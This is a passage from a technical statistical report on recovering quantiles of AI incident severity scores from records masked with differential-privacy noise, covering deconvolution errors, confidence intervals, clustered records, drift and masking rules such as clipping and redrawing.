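These widths are optimistic because the true scores also have little weight at high frequencies. Even so, a million records with normal noise give less detail than 400 records with Laplace noise.

### Simulations

Rates do not say how large the error is in a file of a given size. Ghatak and Roy measured it in their simulations with Laplace-distributed scores of scale 1,000, using four strengths of Laplace noise and 1,000 repetitions for each setting. The true 90th percentile was 1,619. Its root-mean-square error, with the bias in parentheses, was:

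| 95% of noise draws within | 2,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 65 (0) | 29 (−2) |
| 200 | 69 (31) | 31 (13) |
| 500 | 72 (32) | 33 (15) |
| 1,000 | 84 (41) | 41 (19) |
| 2,000 | 128 (60) | 72 (26) |

The strongest noise had a standard deviation about two thirds that of the true scores, close to the ratio in the invented file. At that strength, 10,000 masked records gave a slightly worse estimate than 2,000 unmasked ones.

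With the mildest noise, bias accounts for the whole increase over the unmasked error. With the strongest noise, it accounts for only about 30% of the increase in squared error for 2,000 records, and 16% for 10,000. The rest is random error, so correcting the bias would not help much at that noise level. Ghatak and Roy's conclusion that most of the error is bias is therefore only partly right.

Dattner and colleagues ran a simulation closer to the invented file. They drew 1,000 scores from an exponential distribution and added Laplace noise whose scale equaled the mean score. If the scores are rescaled to a mean of 20, this setup matches the invented file with b = 20. Over 1,000 repetitions, the corrected 90th percentile had an error of 4.5 points, compared with 17 points for the uncorrected masked quantile. At the 10th percentile, the errors were 7.6 and 21 points.

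The correction did not help in the middle of the distribution. The two methods had nearly equal errors at the median (3.4 and 3.5 points), and the uncorrected quantile had the smaller error at the 40th percentile (1.0 points against 2.2). The masked and true distribution functions cross near that point, so there is almost no bias to remove and the correction only adds random error. The estimator also relied on a noise law estimated from 1,000 separate noise draws, so an outsider who knows the law should do somewhat better.

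#### Maximum likelihood

Xiong and colleagues measured the error of maximum likelihood under Laplace noise as the area between the true and estimated distribution functions, which equals the average absolute error over all quantiles. For a fixed noise scale, they proved that this error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−3/16)·√(log n). This rate is slow, but the result does not require the true distribution to be smooth, so it covers files with many identical scores.

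They also asked how much noise a growing file can tolerate. Maximum likelihood still converges to the true distribution if the noise scale b grows more slowly than n^(3/16)/√(log n), where n is the number of scores. If b grows as fast as √n or faster, no method can recover every possible distribution. In that case, the noise gives the average of the masked scores a standard error of √2·b/√n, which does not shrink as the file grows. An outsider could not reliably tell a file with all its scores at the bottom of the scale from one with all of them at the top. What happens between these two growth rates is an open question.

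In the simulations, which used privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to 20, the error fell as the number of records or ε increased. Most of the improvement from raising ε came between very small and moderate budgets, and the error then levelled off. When the noise grew with the number of records, n, the error fell steadily for growth rates up to n^(3/16), showed no clear decline at √n, and often rose at faster rates.

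### Confidence intervals

Ghatak and Roy left confidence intervals for future work. Several methods now exist, and they differ mainly in how they deal with bias.

The simplest way to get an interval for a recovered quantile is the bootstrap. The outsider draws 400 masked scores from the published file with replacement, recomputes the corrected quantile, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (2018) combines the bootstrap with a simple correction, which reads a different quantile from the masked file. In the invented file, 87.2% of masked scores lie at or below the true 90th percentile, so the outsider would read off the 87.2% quantile instead of the 90% one. The outsider has to estimate the 87.2% figure from the file and should re-estimate it in every bootstrap sample.

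The bootstrap captures random error but not smoothing bias. For the 90th percentile of the invented file, a nominal 95% interval that ignored bias would contain the true value about 94% of the time at w = 6.3, 88% at w = 10 and 46% at w = 15. Adding records does not solve this problem if the outsider keeps using Hall and Lahiri's rule. With 10,000 records, an interval for the median would contain the true value about 79% of the time, because the bias is slightly larger than the standard error.

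#### Undersmoothing

One remedy is to choose a bandwidth below the one that minimizes the total error, so that the bias becomes negligible. Adusumilli, Kurisu and colleagues (2020), in *Inference on distribution functions under measurement error*, proved that a bootstrap with such a bandwidth gives a valid band for the whole distribution function over a chosen range:

1. Compute Ĝ over the range with the smaller bandwidth.
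2. Resample the masked scores, recompute the function, and record its largest distance from Ĝ.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of these distances, c.
4. The band is Ĝ(x) ± c. The interval for a quantile contains every score at which the band includes the wanted share.

The band covers all quantiles in the range at once, so it is wider than an interval for a single quantile. When the outsider knows the noise law, the error in the bootstrap approximation shrinks like a power of n for Laplace noise but only logarithmically for normal noise. The proof requires the masked density to stay above some positive level throughout the range, which rules out the far tail.

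Adusumilli and colleagues use the same approach to test whether two sets of noisy data have the same true distribution, and whether one distribution lies above the other throughout. An outsider could use the second test to check whether a lab's incidents became more severe at every quantile from one year to the next.

Undersmoothing makes quantiles recovered from a small file much less precise. In the invented file, reducing w from 6.3 to 3 would raise the standard error of the 90th percentile from 4.0 to 7.2 points.

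#### Allowing for the worst bias

The outsider can instead keep the larger bandwidth and widen the interval to allow for the largest plausible bias. *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis* (Ignatiadis and Wager, 2019) developed this method for normal noise. It applies to averages of any function of the true value, including the share of records below a given score. The user states how irregular the true distribution could be. The method then computes the largest bias under that assumption and finds the half-width that gives the stated coverage for every bias up to that size.

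If the worst bias were 1.0 point and the standard error 4.0, the half-width of a 95% interval would be 8.1 points, compared with 7.8 if there were no bias. With w = 15 and a worst bias of 5.6, the half-width would be about 10.

Ignatiadis and Wager used 10,000 simulated observations to show the danger of ignoring bias. They estimated the probability that a hidden value was positive, given its noisy measurement. Standard 90% intervals worked well when the hidden values formed two separate groups, but when most of them lay close to zero, the intervals' coverage fell to nearly 0% for some measurements. The weakness of their own method is that users cannot determine from the data which assumption to make about the true distribution, so Ignatiadis and Wager recommend trying several.

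#### Intervals without a bandwidth

*Reasonable uncertainty* (2025) describes a third approach, called F-localization. The outsider starts with a confidence set for the distribution of the masked scores. With 400 records, for example, we can be at least 95% confident that this distribution function is within 6.8 percentage points of the observed one at every score. The outsider then finds every distribution of true scores that would produce a masked distribution in this set, and reports the lowest and highest values of the desired quantile among them.

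These intervals hold for all quantiles at once and need no allowance for smoothing bias. They also work for any disclosed masking rule, including clipping and rounding. However, they are wide. With a margin of 6.8 points, the file is consistent with nearly 7% of incidents having enormous scores, so the intervals have no upper limit above roughly the 93rd percentile unless the severity scale has one.

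### The highest quantiles

For the most severe incidents, the small number of records limits accuracy more than the noise does. On average, only four of 400 incidents lie above the 99th percentile of the process, whether or not the lab masks them, and by chance there may be one or eight.

This count gives an exact interval for unmasked scores. Each record has a 1% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile, so the number above it has a binomial distribution, whatever the distribution of severity. *Repro Samples Method for a Performance Guaranteed Inference* (2024) uses this fact to build confidence sets for quantiles, valid at any sample size. With 400 records, between one and eight lie above the 99th percentile with 96% probability, so the interval runs from the ninth-highest score to the highest. In the invented file these two scores average about 77 and 131. Even someone with access to the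 confidential records could therefore say little more than that the 99th percentile is probably between 77 and 131.

Masking with b = 10 raises the approximate standard error of the 99th percentile only moderately, from 10 to 13 points. With 10,000 unmasked records, about 100 would lie above that percentile and the standard error would be 2 points. A file of 400 records is too small to estimate the 99.9th percentile directly, since there is a 67% chance that none of them lies above it. An outsider could extrapolate by assuming, for example, an exponential upper tail, but the estimate would then depend mostly on that assumption. Pooling several years of incidents would help more than reducing the noise, provided the process had not changed over those years.

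### Errors for the invented file

The final table extends the invented file to other noise scales and file sizes. Its figures are calculated, not simulated, using the kernel formula for Ĝ and a bandwidth from Hall and Lahiri's rule. The bias is the shift that smoothing causes in the quantile, and the standard error is the standard error of Ĝ divided by the slope of the smoothed distribution function at the quantile. This approximation is least reliable for b = 50 with 400 records, where the real error is probably larger.

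With 400 records and b = 10, the correction gives a modest but worthwhile improvement. An outsider who read the quantiles directly from the masked file would have errors of 2.4 points at the median and 6.0 at the 90th percentile, compared with 1.7 and 4.1 after correction. With 10,000 records, the uncorrected errors would still be about 2 and 5 points, but the corrected errors would fall to 0.6 and 1.1.

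The table also shows that stronger masking requires more records. To match the accuracy of 400 unmasked records at the 90th percentile, a lab would need roughly 900 masked records with b = 10, about 5,000 with b = 22, and more than 60,000 with b = 50.

Root-mean-square error in severity points, by number of records:

| b | ε if scores are capped at 100 | Median, 400 | Median, 2,000 | Median, 10,000 | 90th percentile, 400 | 90th percentile, 2,000 | 90th percentile, 10,000 |
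|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 22 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 14 | 8.5 | 5.2 |

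## When the records are related or change over time

The errors in the table above are for i.i.d. records. A lab's records will rarely be i.i.d., because one fault can cause many incidents, and models, users and logging rules change. Relations among records do not make it harder to recover a file quantile, which describes the incidents the lab has logged. But they can make the process quantile, which describes the incidents the lab's systems tend to produce, much less certain.

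### Why lab records are not independent

Careful merging removes most duplicate reports of an incident, but not all. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools three public sources, keeps records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident. This can leave duplicates, but it avoids losing an incident by merging it into a different one.

Even after perfect merging, different incidents can share a cause. A faulty update to a safety filter might cause 20 incidents with 20 different users, all of similar severity. Evaluation items are related in the same way when they share a text passage or a prompt template.

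The process that produces the records also changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the detection and reporting criteria behind figures from OpenAI and Anthropic may change. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools all change over time.

### The file quantile

For the file quantile, the outsider can treat the true scores as fixed numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Only the noise is random. Let Gₙ(x) be the share of these scores at or below x. The masked score of record i is at or below z when xᵢ ≤ z − Yᵢ, so the expected share of masked scores at or below z is

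(1/n) Σ P(xᵢ + Yᵢ ≤ z) = (1/n) Σ ∫ 1[xᵢ ≤ z − y] f(y) dy = ∫ Gₙ(z − y) f(y) dy,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the convolution equation from before, with the file's own distribution function in place of G. The derivation makes no assumption about where the scores came from. It needs only that the noise follows the same law whatever the score, a condition that clipping, for example, would break.

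If the lab also draws the noise separately for each record, the actual share of masked scores below a given value stays close to the expected share. With 400 records, its standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. The error depends on the scores and not on how they are related, so quantiles are equally easy to recover from 400 unrelated incidents and from 20 faults that produced the same 400 scores.

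In an extreme case, one fault produces 400 incidents that all score exactly 20. Every quantile of the file is 20, and 95% of the time the average masked score would be within about 1.4 points of 20. But the file contains only one fault, so it gives almost no information about how severe the next fault will be.

The file quantile is the right target for measuring how bad last year's incidents were, while the process quantile is the right one for judging whether a lab's systems are becoming more dangerous.

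### What related records cost

Survey statisticians measure the cost of related records with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kish's definition from 1965: the actual variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of records. For an average over clusters of equal size m, it is approximately

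1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same cluster.

Suppose the 400 records in the invented file come from 20 faults with 20 incidents each, and ρ = 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 400 records give an estimate of the average severity about as precise as 60 independent records would.

This figure does not carry over directly to quantiles. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that the relevant correlation is between two yes-or-no answers, namely whether each record lies below the quantile. For the quantile with a share p of the process below it, this correlation is

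ρ(p) = [P(both records lie below) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The design effect for the quantile is 1 + (m − 1)ρ(p). If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives:

| Estimate | Correlation | Design effect | 400 records count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 | 6.7 | 60 |
| Median | 0.19 | 4.7 | 85 |
| 90th percentile | 0.13 | 3.5 | 116 |
| 99th percentile | 0.05 | 1.9 | 213 |

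Stretching the scale does not change which records lie below a quantile, so the quantile rows also hold for exponential scores whose ranks are related in the same way. The 99th percentile is still hard to estimate, because even with 213 independent records, only about two would lie above it.

Noonan found a similar pattern in real data. A sample of about 1,000 sentences, made up of whole documents, estimated the median as precisely as 217 independent sentences would, and the 95th percentile as precisely as 621 would. But correlation need not weaken at higher percentiles. Noonan constructs pairs of scores that have zero correlation, yet whether one score exceeds the 90th percentile has a correlation of 0.44 with whether the other does. Something similar could happen at a lab if its worst faults made nearly every resulting incident severe. The 90th percentile would then depend mainly on how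 many such faults occurred.

Unequal cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If one fault caused 210 of the 400 incidents and 19 others caused 10 each, the average cluster would still have 20 records, but the formula uses the size-weighted average, Σm²/Σm, which is 115. With ρ = 0.3, the 400 records would estimate the average only about as precisely as 11 independent records.

Adding records from the same faults helps little. Doubling the incidents per fault from 20 to 40 would raise the effective number of incidents at the 90th percentile from 116 to about 133, while adding 20 new faults with 20 incidents each would raise it to 232.

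#### Combining clustering with masking

The variance of a recovered process quantile has two parts. One comes from the noise and is the same however the records are related. The other comes from the choice of records, and only this part grows with clustering. For the 90th percentile of the invented file, with b = 10 and a bandwidth of 6.3, the standard errors are:

| Target | Standard error |
|---|---|
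| File quantile, related or unrelated records | 3.0 points |
| Process quantile, unrelated records | 4.0 points |
| Process quantile, 20 clusters of 20 | 6.1 points |

Without masking, the last figure would be 5.6. Masking therefore adds a third to the standard error when the records are unrelated, but only about a tenth when they are clustered. A lab whose incidents come from a few faults loses little precision in estimating the process when it masks its records.

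An outsider who applies the ordinary bootstrap to single records would get about 4.0 points in all three cases. This overstates the uncertainty in the file quantile and understates the uncertainty in the process quantile of a clustered file.

### Theory for related records

In *Adaptive Density Deconvolution with Dependent Inputs*, Comte, Dedecker and Taupin studied how fast the error shrinks as a file of related records grows. They assume that the noise law is known, the noise draws are i.i.d. and independent of the scores, and the process does not change over time. The scores may depend on one another, but the dependence must fade as records get further apart.

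Their central calculation explains why deconvolution does not amplify the relations between records. For two different records j and k,

Cov(e^(isZⱼ), e^(isZₖ)) = Cov(e^(isXⱼ), e^(isXₖ)) · |φ_Y(s)|².

The noise shrinks the covariance by |φ_Y(s)|². Deconvolution divides each record's contribution by φ_Y(s), which restores the covariance. The error from individual noise draws does not shrink this way, so the division amplifies it.

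For large enough files, the amplified error dominates, and dependence does not affect the rate. With Laplace noise, the average squared error of the estimated density shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+5)), where s measures the density's smoothness. Comte and colleagues also give an automatic way to choose the amount of smoothing that does not require the outsider to know how strongly the records are related. They prove that it works for Laplace noise if a standard measure of dependence between records k places apart falls faster than k^(−2.4), and for normal noise under the weaker condition that the sum of this measure over all distances is finite.

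Li (2008), in *Asymptotic normality for deconvolution kernel density estimators from random fields*, reached a similar result for records on a grid whose dependence fades with distance. In large samples, the density estimate is approximately normally distributed, with the same variance as for independent records.

These results are less reassuring for a file of realistic size, because the error is larger than for independent records, even though it shrinks at the same rate. With 10,000 records in clusters of 20, the choice of records would still add slightly more error to the estimated 90th percentile than masking would (1.1 points against 0.9).

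Kulik (2008), in *Nonparametric deconvolution problem for dependent sequences*, studied a stronger form of dependence called long-range dependence, in which the correlation between scores j records apart falls like j^(−κ), with κ between 0 and 1, so slowly that the correlations add up to infinity. Slow swings in a lab's customer base could produce dependence like this. Kulik assumes that each score is a weighted sum of independent past shocks. With normal noise, the rate is already so slow that long-range dependence does not slow it further. With Laplace noise, Kulik finds that long-range dependence slows estimation of the density if κ is below 8/9 and always slows estimation of the distribution function.

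The rates for Laplace noise are probably too pessimistic. The total area of the deconvolution kernel is 1 for any bandwidth, because it equals the ratio of the two characteristic functions at frequency zero, but the rates rely on a lemma in which this area grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks. Without that growth, long-range dependence adds an error of order n^(−κ/2) to the distribution function, the same as for unmasked scores. This error shrinks more slowly than the n^(−2/7) rate for Laplace noise only if κ is below 4/7. With κ = 0.4, halving it would take 32 times as many records.

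### Evaluation scores

The use of clustered standard errors in language model evaluation goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, adapted a method from the social sciences to benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP, for example, asks several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. On real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard errors exceeded the ordinary ones by these factors:

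| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Questions count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

The same method works for masked scores, because the estimate Ĝ(x) is an average too. Let Tᵢ be record i's term in that average. The clustered standard error of Ĝ(x) is

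(1/n) · √[ Σ_c ( Σ_(i in c) (Tᵢ − Ĝ(x)) )² ],

where the outer sum runs over clusters and the inner one over the records in each cluster. Dividing by the slope of Ĝ gives the standard error of the quantile. The formula accounts for the noise and the clustering together, but the outsider has to know which masked scores belong to the same cluster.

Clustered standard errors also need enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8–12%. A file with 20 faults is at the top of that range, so its clustered standard errors would tend to be too small.

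Some later studies have adopted the approach. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 responses to each prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the study's 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark, resamples matched pairs of scenarios as units, then repeats the analysis with 43 families of templates. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), clustering by subject left unresolved five or six of the nine comparisons between neighboring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

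*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that resamples whole clusters. Chandrahas writes, however, that the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model without testing whether the gap between models could be due to chance.

Clustering matters especially for rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified when tested on 299 approximately independent prompts. If the prompts were instead variants of 30 templates, and all variants of a template succeeded or failed together, the same model would pass about 74% of the time.

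### Pooled quantiles and drift

When a file covers several models or periods, its distribution function is the average of their distribution functions, weighted by each one's share of the records. A pooled quantile can therefore change simply because the shares have changed.

Suppose a lab runs an agent with access to company networks and a simpler chatbot. In the first year, the severity of their incidents is exponential with means of 30 and 10. In the second year both means rise by 10%, but the chatbot gains many users and produces most of the incidents:

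| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, number of incidents | 200 | 40 |
| Agent, 90th percentile | 69.1 | 76.0 |
| Chatbot, number of incidents | 200 | 360 |
| Chatbot, 90th percentile | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| Both, 90th percentile | 49.4 | 29.9 |

The pooled 90th percentile falls by 40% even though both systems' incidents became more severe. Deconvolution would recover the pooled figures correctly, but they would still be misleading. An outsider who knows which system each record belongs to can avoid this by holding each system's share fixed. With half the weight on each system in both years, the 90th percentile rises from 49.4 to 54.3.

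Splitting the file makes each estimate less precise. With 40 incidents, the agent's 90th percentile has a standard error of about 16 points even without masking, so the outsider could not confirm a rise of 7 points. The outsider could still see that the fall in the pooled figure came from the change in shares.

Changes in detection have a similar effect. If better monitoring added 200 incidents scoring below 5 to the 400 in the invented file, the 90th percentile would fall from 46.1 to 37.9 and the median from 13.9 to 5.8, although no incident had become milder. Readers cannot tell from the published scores that detection caused the drop. Noonan describes two populations that look identical after an unknown filter has removed some records, even though the same cutoff has 90% of one population below it and 82% of the other.

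Late discoveries distort the data for the most recent period. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. A lab's latest quarter will look worse than it was if severe incidents come to light faster than mild ones, and better if severe incidents take longer to investigate.

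Drift can also make clustering seem stronger than it is. If every fault affects only one model, differences between models look like similarity among records from the same fault. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends calculating the design effect within each group for this reason. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 3.83 within groups and 5.35 on the pooled data. An outsider who wants one model's quantile should use the correlation within that model's records.

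### What to publish with the scores

Outsiders need the period and model for each masked score, the dates of any changes in detection or scoring rules, and some information about clusters. If a new rule adds incidents the old one would have missed, the lab should mark them so that outsiders can compare the periods before and after the change on the same basis.

These labels reduce privacy. If a lab divides 400 records among four quarters and five models, each combination has 20 records on average. A competitor who knows when an incident happened and which model was involved could narrow the search from 400 masked scores to about 20, or to one if the combination has a single record. The privacy budget for the score does not change, because its definition already allows for a reader who knows which record is the target. But the noise does not protect the labels, and with b = 10 and scores capped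 at 100, the budget is 10, which gives the score little protection. The lab should therefore merge quarters or models until each combination has perhaps 50 records.

Cluster labels are riskier, because a reader could average the noise away across incidents from the same fault. A list of cluster sizes, not linked to the scores, reveals less and still allows a worst-case calculation. If cluster size is unrelated to severity, a file of n records is at least as informative for estimating a quantile as n²/Σm² independent records, where m is the size of each cluster, however strongly the records within a cluster are related. This lower bound is 20 for 20 equal clusters, and 3.5 if one fault caused 210 of the 400 incidents. The list of sizes can still reveal something, since a cluster of 210 might point to a fault that users already know about.

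For most files, the best compromise is for the lab to calculate and publish clustered standard errors for a few quantiles, along with the number of clusters and the share of records in the largest one. Outsiders would have to trust these standard errors, but they could still recover the file's quantiles from the masked scores.

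## When the noise depends on the true score

Related records leave the file's quantiles recoverable because the noise still has nothing to do with the scores. Many ordinary ways of tidying a masked file break that condition. The dependence can enter in at least six ways:

- **Clipping.** The lab publishes 0 whenever a masked score is negative, or 100 whenever it exceeds 100.
- **Rounding.** The lab rounds masked scores to whole numbers or tens.
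- **Redrawing.** The lab draws new noise until the masked score looks plausible.
- **Proportional noise.** Severe incidents get more noise than mild ones.
- **Exact totals.** The lab adjusts the noise so that the masked scores add up to the true total.
- **Favorable draws.** The lab draws several sets of noise and publishes the one that makes its incidents look mildest.

If a lab caps or rounds the true scores before adding noise, an outsider can recover the distribution of the capped or rounded scores in the usual way. The problems come from changes the lab makes after adding the noise.

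### Subindependence

*A nonparametric statistical method for deconvolving densities* gives the usual warning that deconvolution generally fails if the error depends on the true value. The exact condition is weaker than independence. Plain deconvolution divides φ_Z by φ_Y, so it needs only

E[e^(is(X+Y))] = E[e^(isX)] · E[e^(isY)] for every frequency s,

with Y following the disclosed noise law. Schennach (2018), in *Convolution without independence*, calls variables that satisfy this equation subindependent. Equivalently, the distribution of X + Y is the one that would result from adding independent draws from the two separate distributions. Full independence requires much more, namely that E[e^(i(sX+vY))] factor in the same way for every pair of frequencies s and v.

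Variables can be subindependent without being independent. Suppose the true scores are 10, 20 and 30, the noise is −10, 0 or +10, and the pairs have these probabilities:

| True score | Noise −10 | Noise 0 | Noise +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| 30 | 2/9 | 0 | 1/9 |

The noise depends on the score, since a 10 never moves up and a 20 never moves down. But the masked scores 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 have probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, the same as if all nine pairs were equally likely, so deconvolution would still recover the right distribution.

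Schennach argues that subindependence is about as weak as the common assumption that the noise averages zero at every true score, E[Y | X] = 0, because each restricts the joint characteristic function only along a line in the plane of frequencies (s, v). Subindependence restricts its value on the line v = s, and the conditional-mean assumption restricts its slope along the line v = 0. Independence restricts the function over the whole plane. Her point is that results derived under independence survive some large departures from it. She does not suggest starting from subindependence, which she considers an unnatural assumption for an economic model.

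This argument counts restrictions but does not show that real masking rules are likely to satisfy them, and the usual ones do not. Any rule that keeps masked scores at or above 0 fails if some true scores are close to 0 and the noise is sometimes negative. Independent draws from the distributions of true scores and noise would then sometimes add up to a negative number, but the lab never publishes a negative score.

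Proportional noise violates subindependence even when it averages zero at every score. Expanding (X + Y)³ shows that subindependence then requires E[XY²] = E[X]·E[Y²], so the size of the noise cannot rise with the score. Suppose each score in the invented file gets noise with a standard deviation of half that score. The overall noise variance is 200, the same as for Laplace noise with b = 10, but E[XY²] is 12,000 and E[X]·E[Y²] is 4,000.

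#### Testing for it

Schennach proposes three tests. All of them need both the scores and the noise, so the lab can run them but an outsider cannot.

1. Estimate the three characteristic functions, and add up the squared gap between φ_X·φ_Y and φ_(X+Y) over all frequencies, with less weight on high ones. This can detect any departure in a large enough sample, and tends to work best for smooth distributions.
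2. Check whether the average of (X + Y)^k matches the value implied by the separate averages of powers of X and Y, for k up to some limit. This is the easiest test, but it misses departures that appear only in higher powers.
3. Pair each score with the noise from a randomly chosen record, and compare the distribution of these sums with that of the actual masked scores. This tends to work best for distributions that are not smooth.

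In the invented file with redrawing, about 9% of the shuffled sums in the third test would be negative, but none of the masked scores would be. With 400 records, the standard comparison detects only gaps larger than about 9.6 percentage points, so it could easily miss this one. The lab can avoid the problem by running its masking code on 100,000 simulated scores.

### Clipping and redrawing

A lab might think that the 67 or so negative scores in the invented file look like mistakes and remove them.

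If the lab sets negative noisy scores to 0, outsiders lose almost no information. The formula G(x) = H(x) − b²·h′(x) still holds for x above 0, because clipping at 0 changes neither H nor h′ there. The kernel version also uses scores a few bandwidths away, so with a bandwidth of 6.3 it is slightly inaccurate below about 19 points.

An outsider can repair this by replacing each published 0 with the negative of a random draw from an exponential distribution with mean 10. The resulting file has the right distribution because the sizes of the negative scores follow that exponential distribution whatever the true scores are. Maximum likelihood does not need this step, since it moves negative scores to 0 anyway. Outsiders do lose the check on b that uses the sizes of the negative scores.

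Redrawing does more damage. If the lab draws noise until the masked score is positive, a true score x produces a published value z with density

f(z − x) / (1 − (1/2)e^(−x/10)) for z above 0,

where f is the Laplace density. The divisor is the chance that a single draw gives a positive result. It is 1/2 for a true score of 0 and almost 1 for a score of 60, so redrawing changes the noise mainly for mild incidents.

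The table shows what an outsider would get from a very large redrawn file, with no smoothing:

| Quantile | True | Redrawn file, uncorrected | Redrawn file, plain Laplace formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 18.1 | 14.7 |
| 90% | 46.1 | 51.6 | 46.1 |

The plain formula is still almost exact at the 90th percentile, but at the 10th it is worse than no correction. Just above 0, the formula gives a share of −25%, which clearly shows that the masking rule is not the one the outsider assumed. Smoothing increases the error in the middle of the scale. With a bandwidth of 6.3, the estimated median is about 16, compared with 14.8 if the lab had published the negative scores.

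Once the lab discloses the redrawing, maximum likelihood needs only two changes. The outsider adds 0 to the list of candidate true scores and uses the density above instead of f when dividing each masked score among the candidates. For a masked score of 12 and equally weighted candidates of 0, 12 and 30, using this density raises the share assigned to 0 from 21% to 31%. The best-fitting distribution still puts weight only on masked scores and 0. The outsider can also correct the kernel method by multiplying the density it recovers at each score x by 1 − (1/2)e^(−x/10).

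Clipping and redrawing both raise the average. Liu (2016), in *Statistical Properties of Sanitized Results from Differentially Private Laplace Mechanism*, derived the bias for each and proved that the bias from clipping is never larger than the bias from redrawing. With b = 10 and no upper limit, an incident with a true score of 0 averages 5 after clipping and 10 after redrawing. The average of the invented file rises from 20 to 21.7 with clipping and to 23.9 with redrawing.

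#### The effect on privacy

*The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (Holohan, Braghin and colleagues, 2018) showed that redrawing can weaken the privacy guarantee. A published value can then be 4.4 times as likely under a true score of 0 as under a true score of 10, instead of at most 2.7 times. Clipping cannot weaken the guarantee, because it uses only the masked score.

For the full scale, ε depends on which limits the lab enforces. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 100. If the lab redraws only negative values, ε rises from 10 to 10.7 with b = 10, and from 2 to 2.6 with b = 50. If it also redraws values above 100, ε stays at 10 and 2. Holohan and colleagues identify this as the one exception to their warning, because the same b is enough when a single record can move the true value across the whole permitted range.

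#### Why the noise law is not enough

"Laplace noise with b = 10" describes the original, clipped and redrawn files equally well. The masked median is 15.9 in the original and clipped files but 18.1 in the redrawn one. An outsider would notice the missing negative values but could not easily tell whether the lab had redrawn them or dropped the minus signs, and the two procedures need different corrections.

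*Causal Discovery Under Local Privacy (2023)* lists a third way to keep values in range, which is to replace any value outside the limits with one drawn uniformly at random from the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, this would spread the 67 negative scores across the full range. About seven would land above 90, although only about four of the 400 true scores are that high.

What the outsider needs is the masking rule K(z | x), the chance that the lab publishes a value at or below z when the true score is x. The equation to solve is then

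H(z) = ∫ K(z | x) dG(x),

which reduces to the convolution equation when K depends only on z − x. Maximum likelihood can use any such rule.

The lab should publish the rule as a formula or code, because the names for such rules are ambiguous. Holohan and colleagues use "truncation" to mean clipping, while Liu uses it to mean redrawing.

Rounding is the mildest of these changes. Rounding masked scores to the nearest 10 would move the recovered 90th percentile of the invented file by only about 0.2 points. But a lab that wants whole numbers can avoid the issue by rounding the true scores first and adding whole-number noise. The discrete Laplace distribution gives each whole number r a probability proportional to e^(−|r|/b). With b = 10, the share of true scores equal to k is

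g(k) = h(k) − 99.9·[h(k+1) − 2h(k) + h(k−1)],

where h(k) is the share of masked scores equal to k. This is nearly the same correction as for continuous noise, with differences in place of derivatives.

### Proportional noise and exact totals

If the lab multiplies each score by a positive random factor drawn independently of the score, the noise is additive on the log scale, and the outsider can work with the logarithms as before.

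Overlooking this dependence can cause large errors. Suppose a lab multiplies each score in the invented file by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives noise with an overall variance of 200. An outsider who assumed additive Laplace noise with the same variance would estimate the 90th percentile at 45, close to the true value of 46, but would estimate the median at 0 instead of 14 and the 99th percentile at 114 instead of 92.

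Multiplication also leaves a score of 0 unchanged, so anyone who saw a 0 would know that the incident was rated harmless. The lab could avoid this by also adding noise to every score, so that the total noise has a standard deviation of, for example, 5 + 0.3x. Taking logarithms would then no longer help, but maximum likelihood would still work if the lab disclosed the rule.

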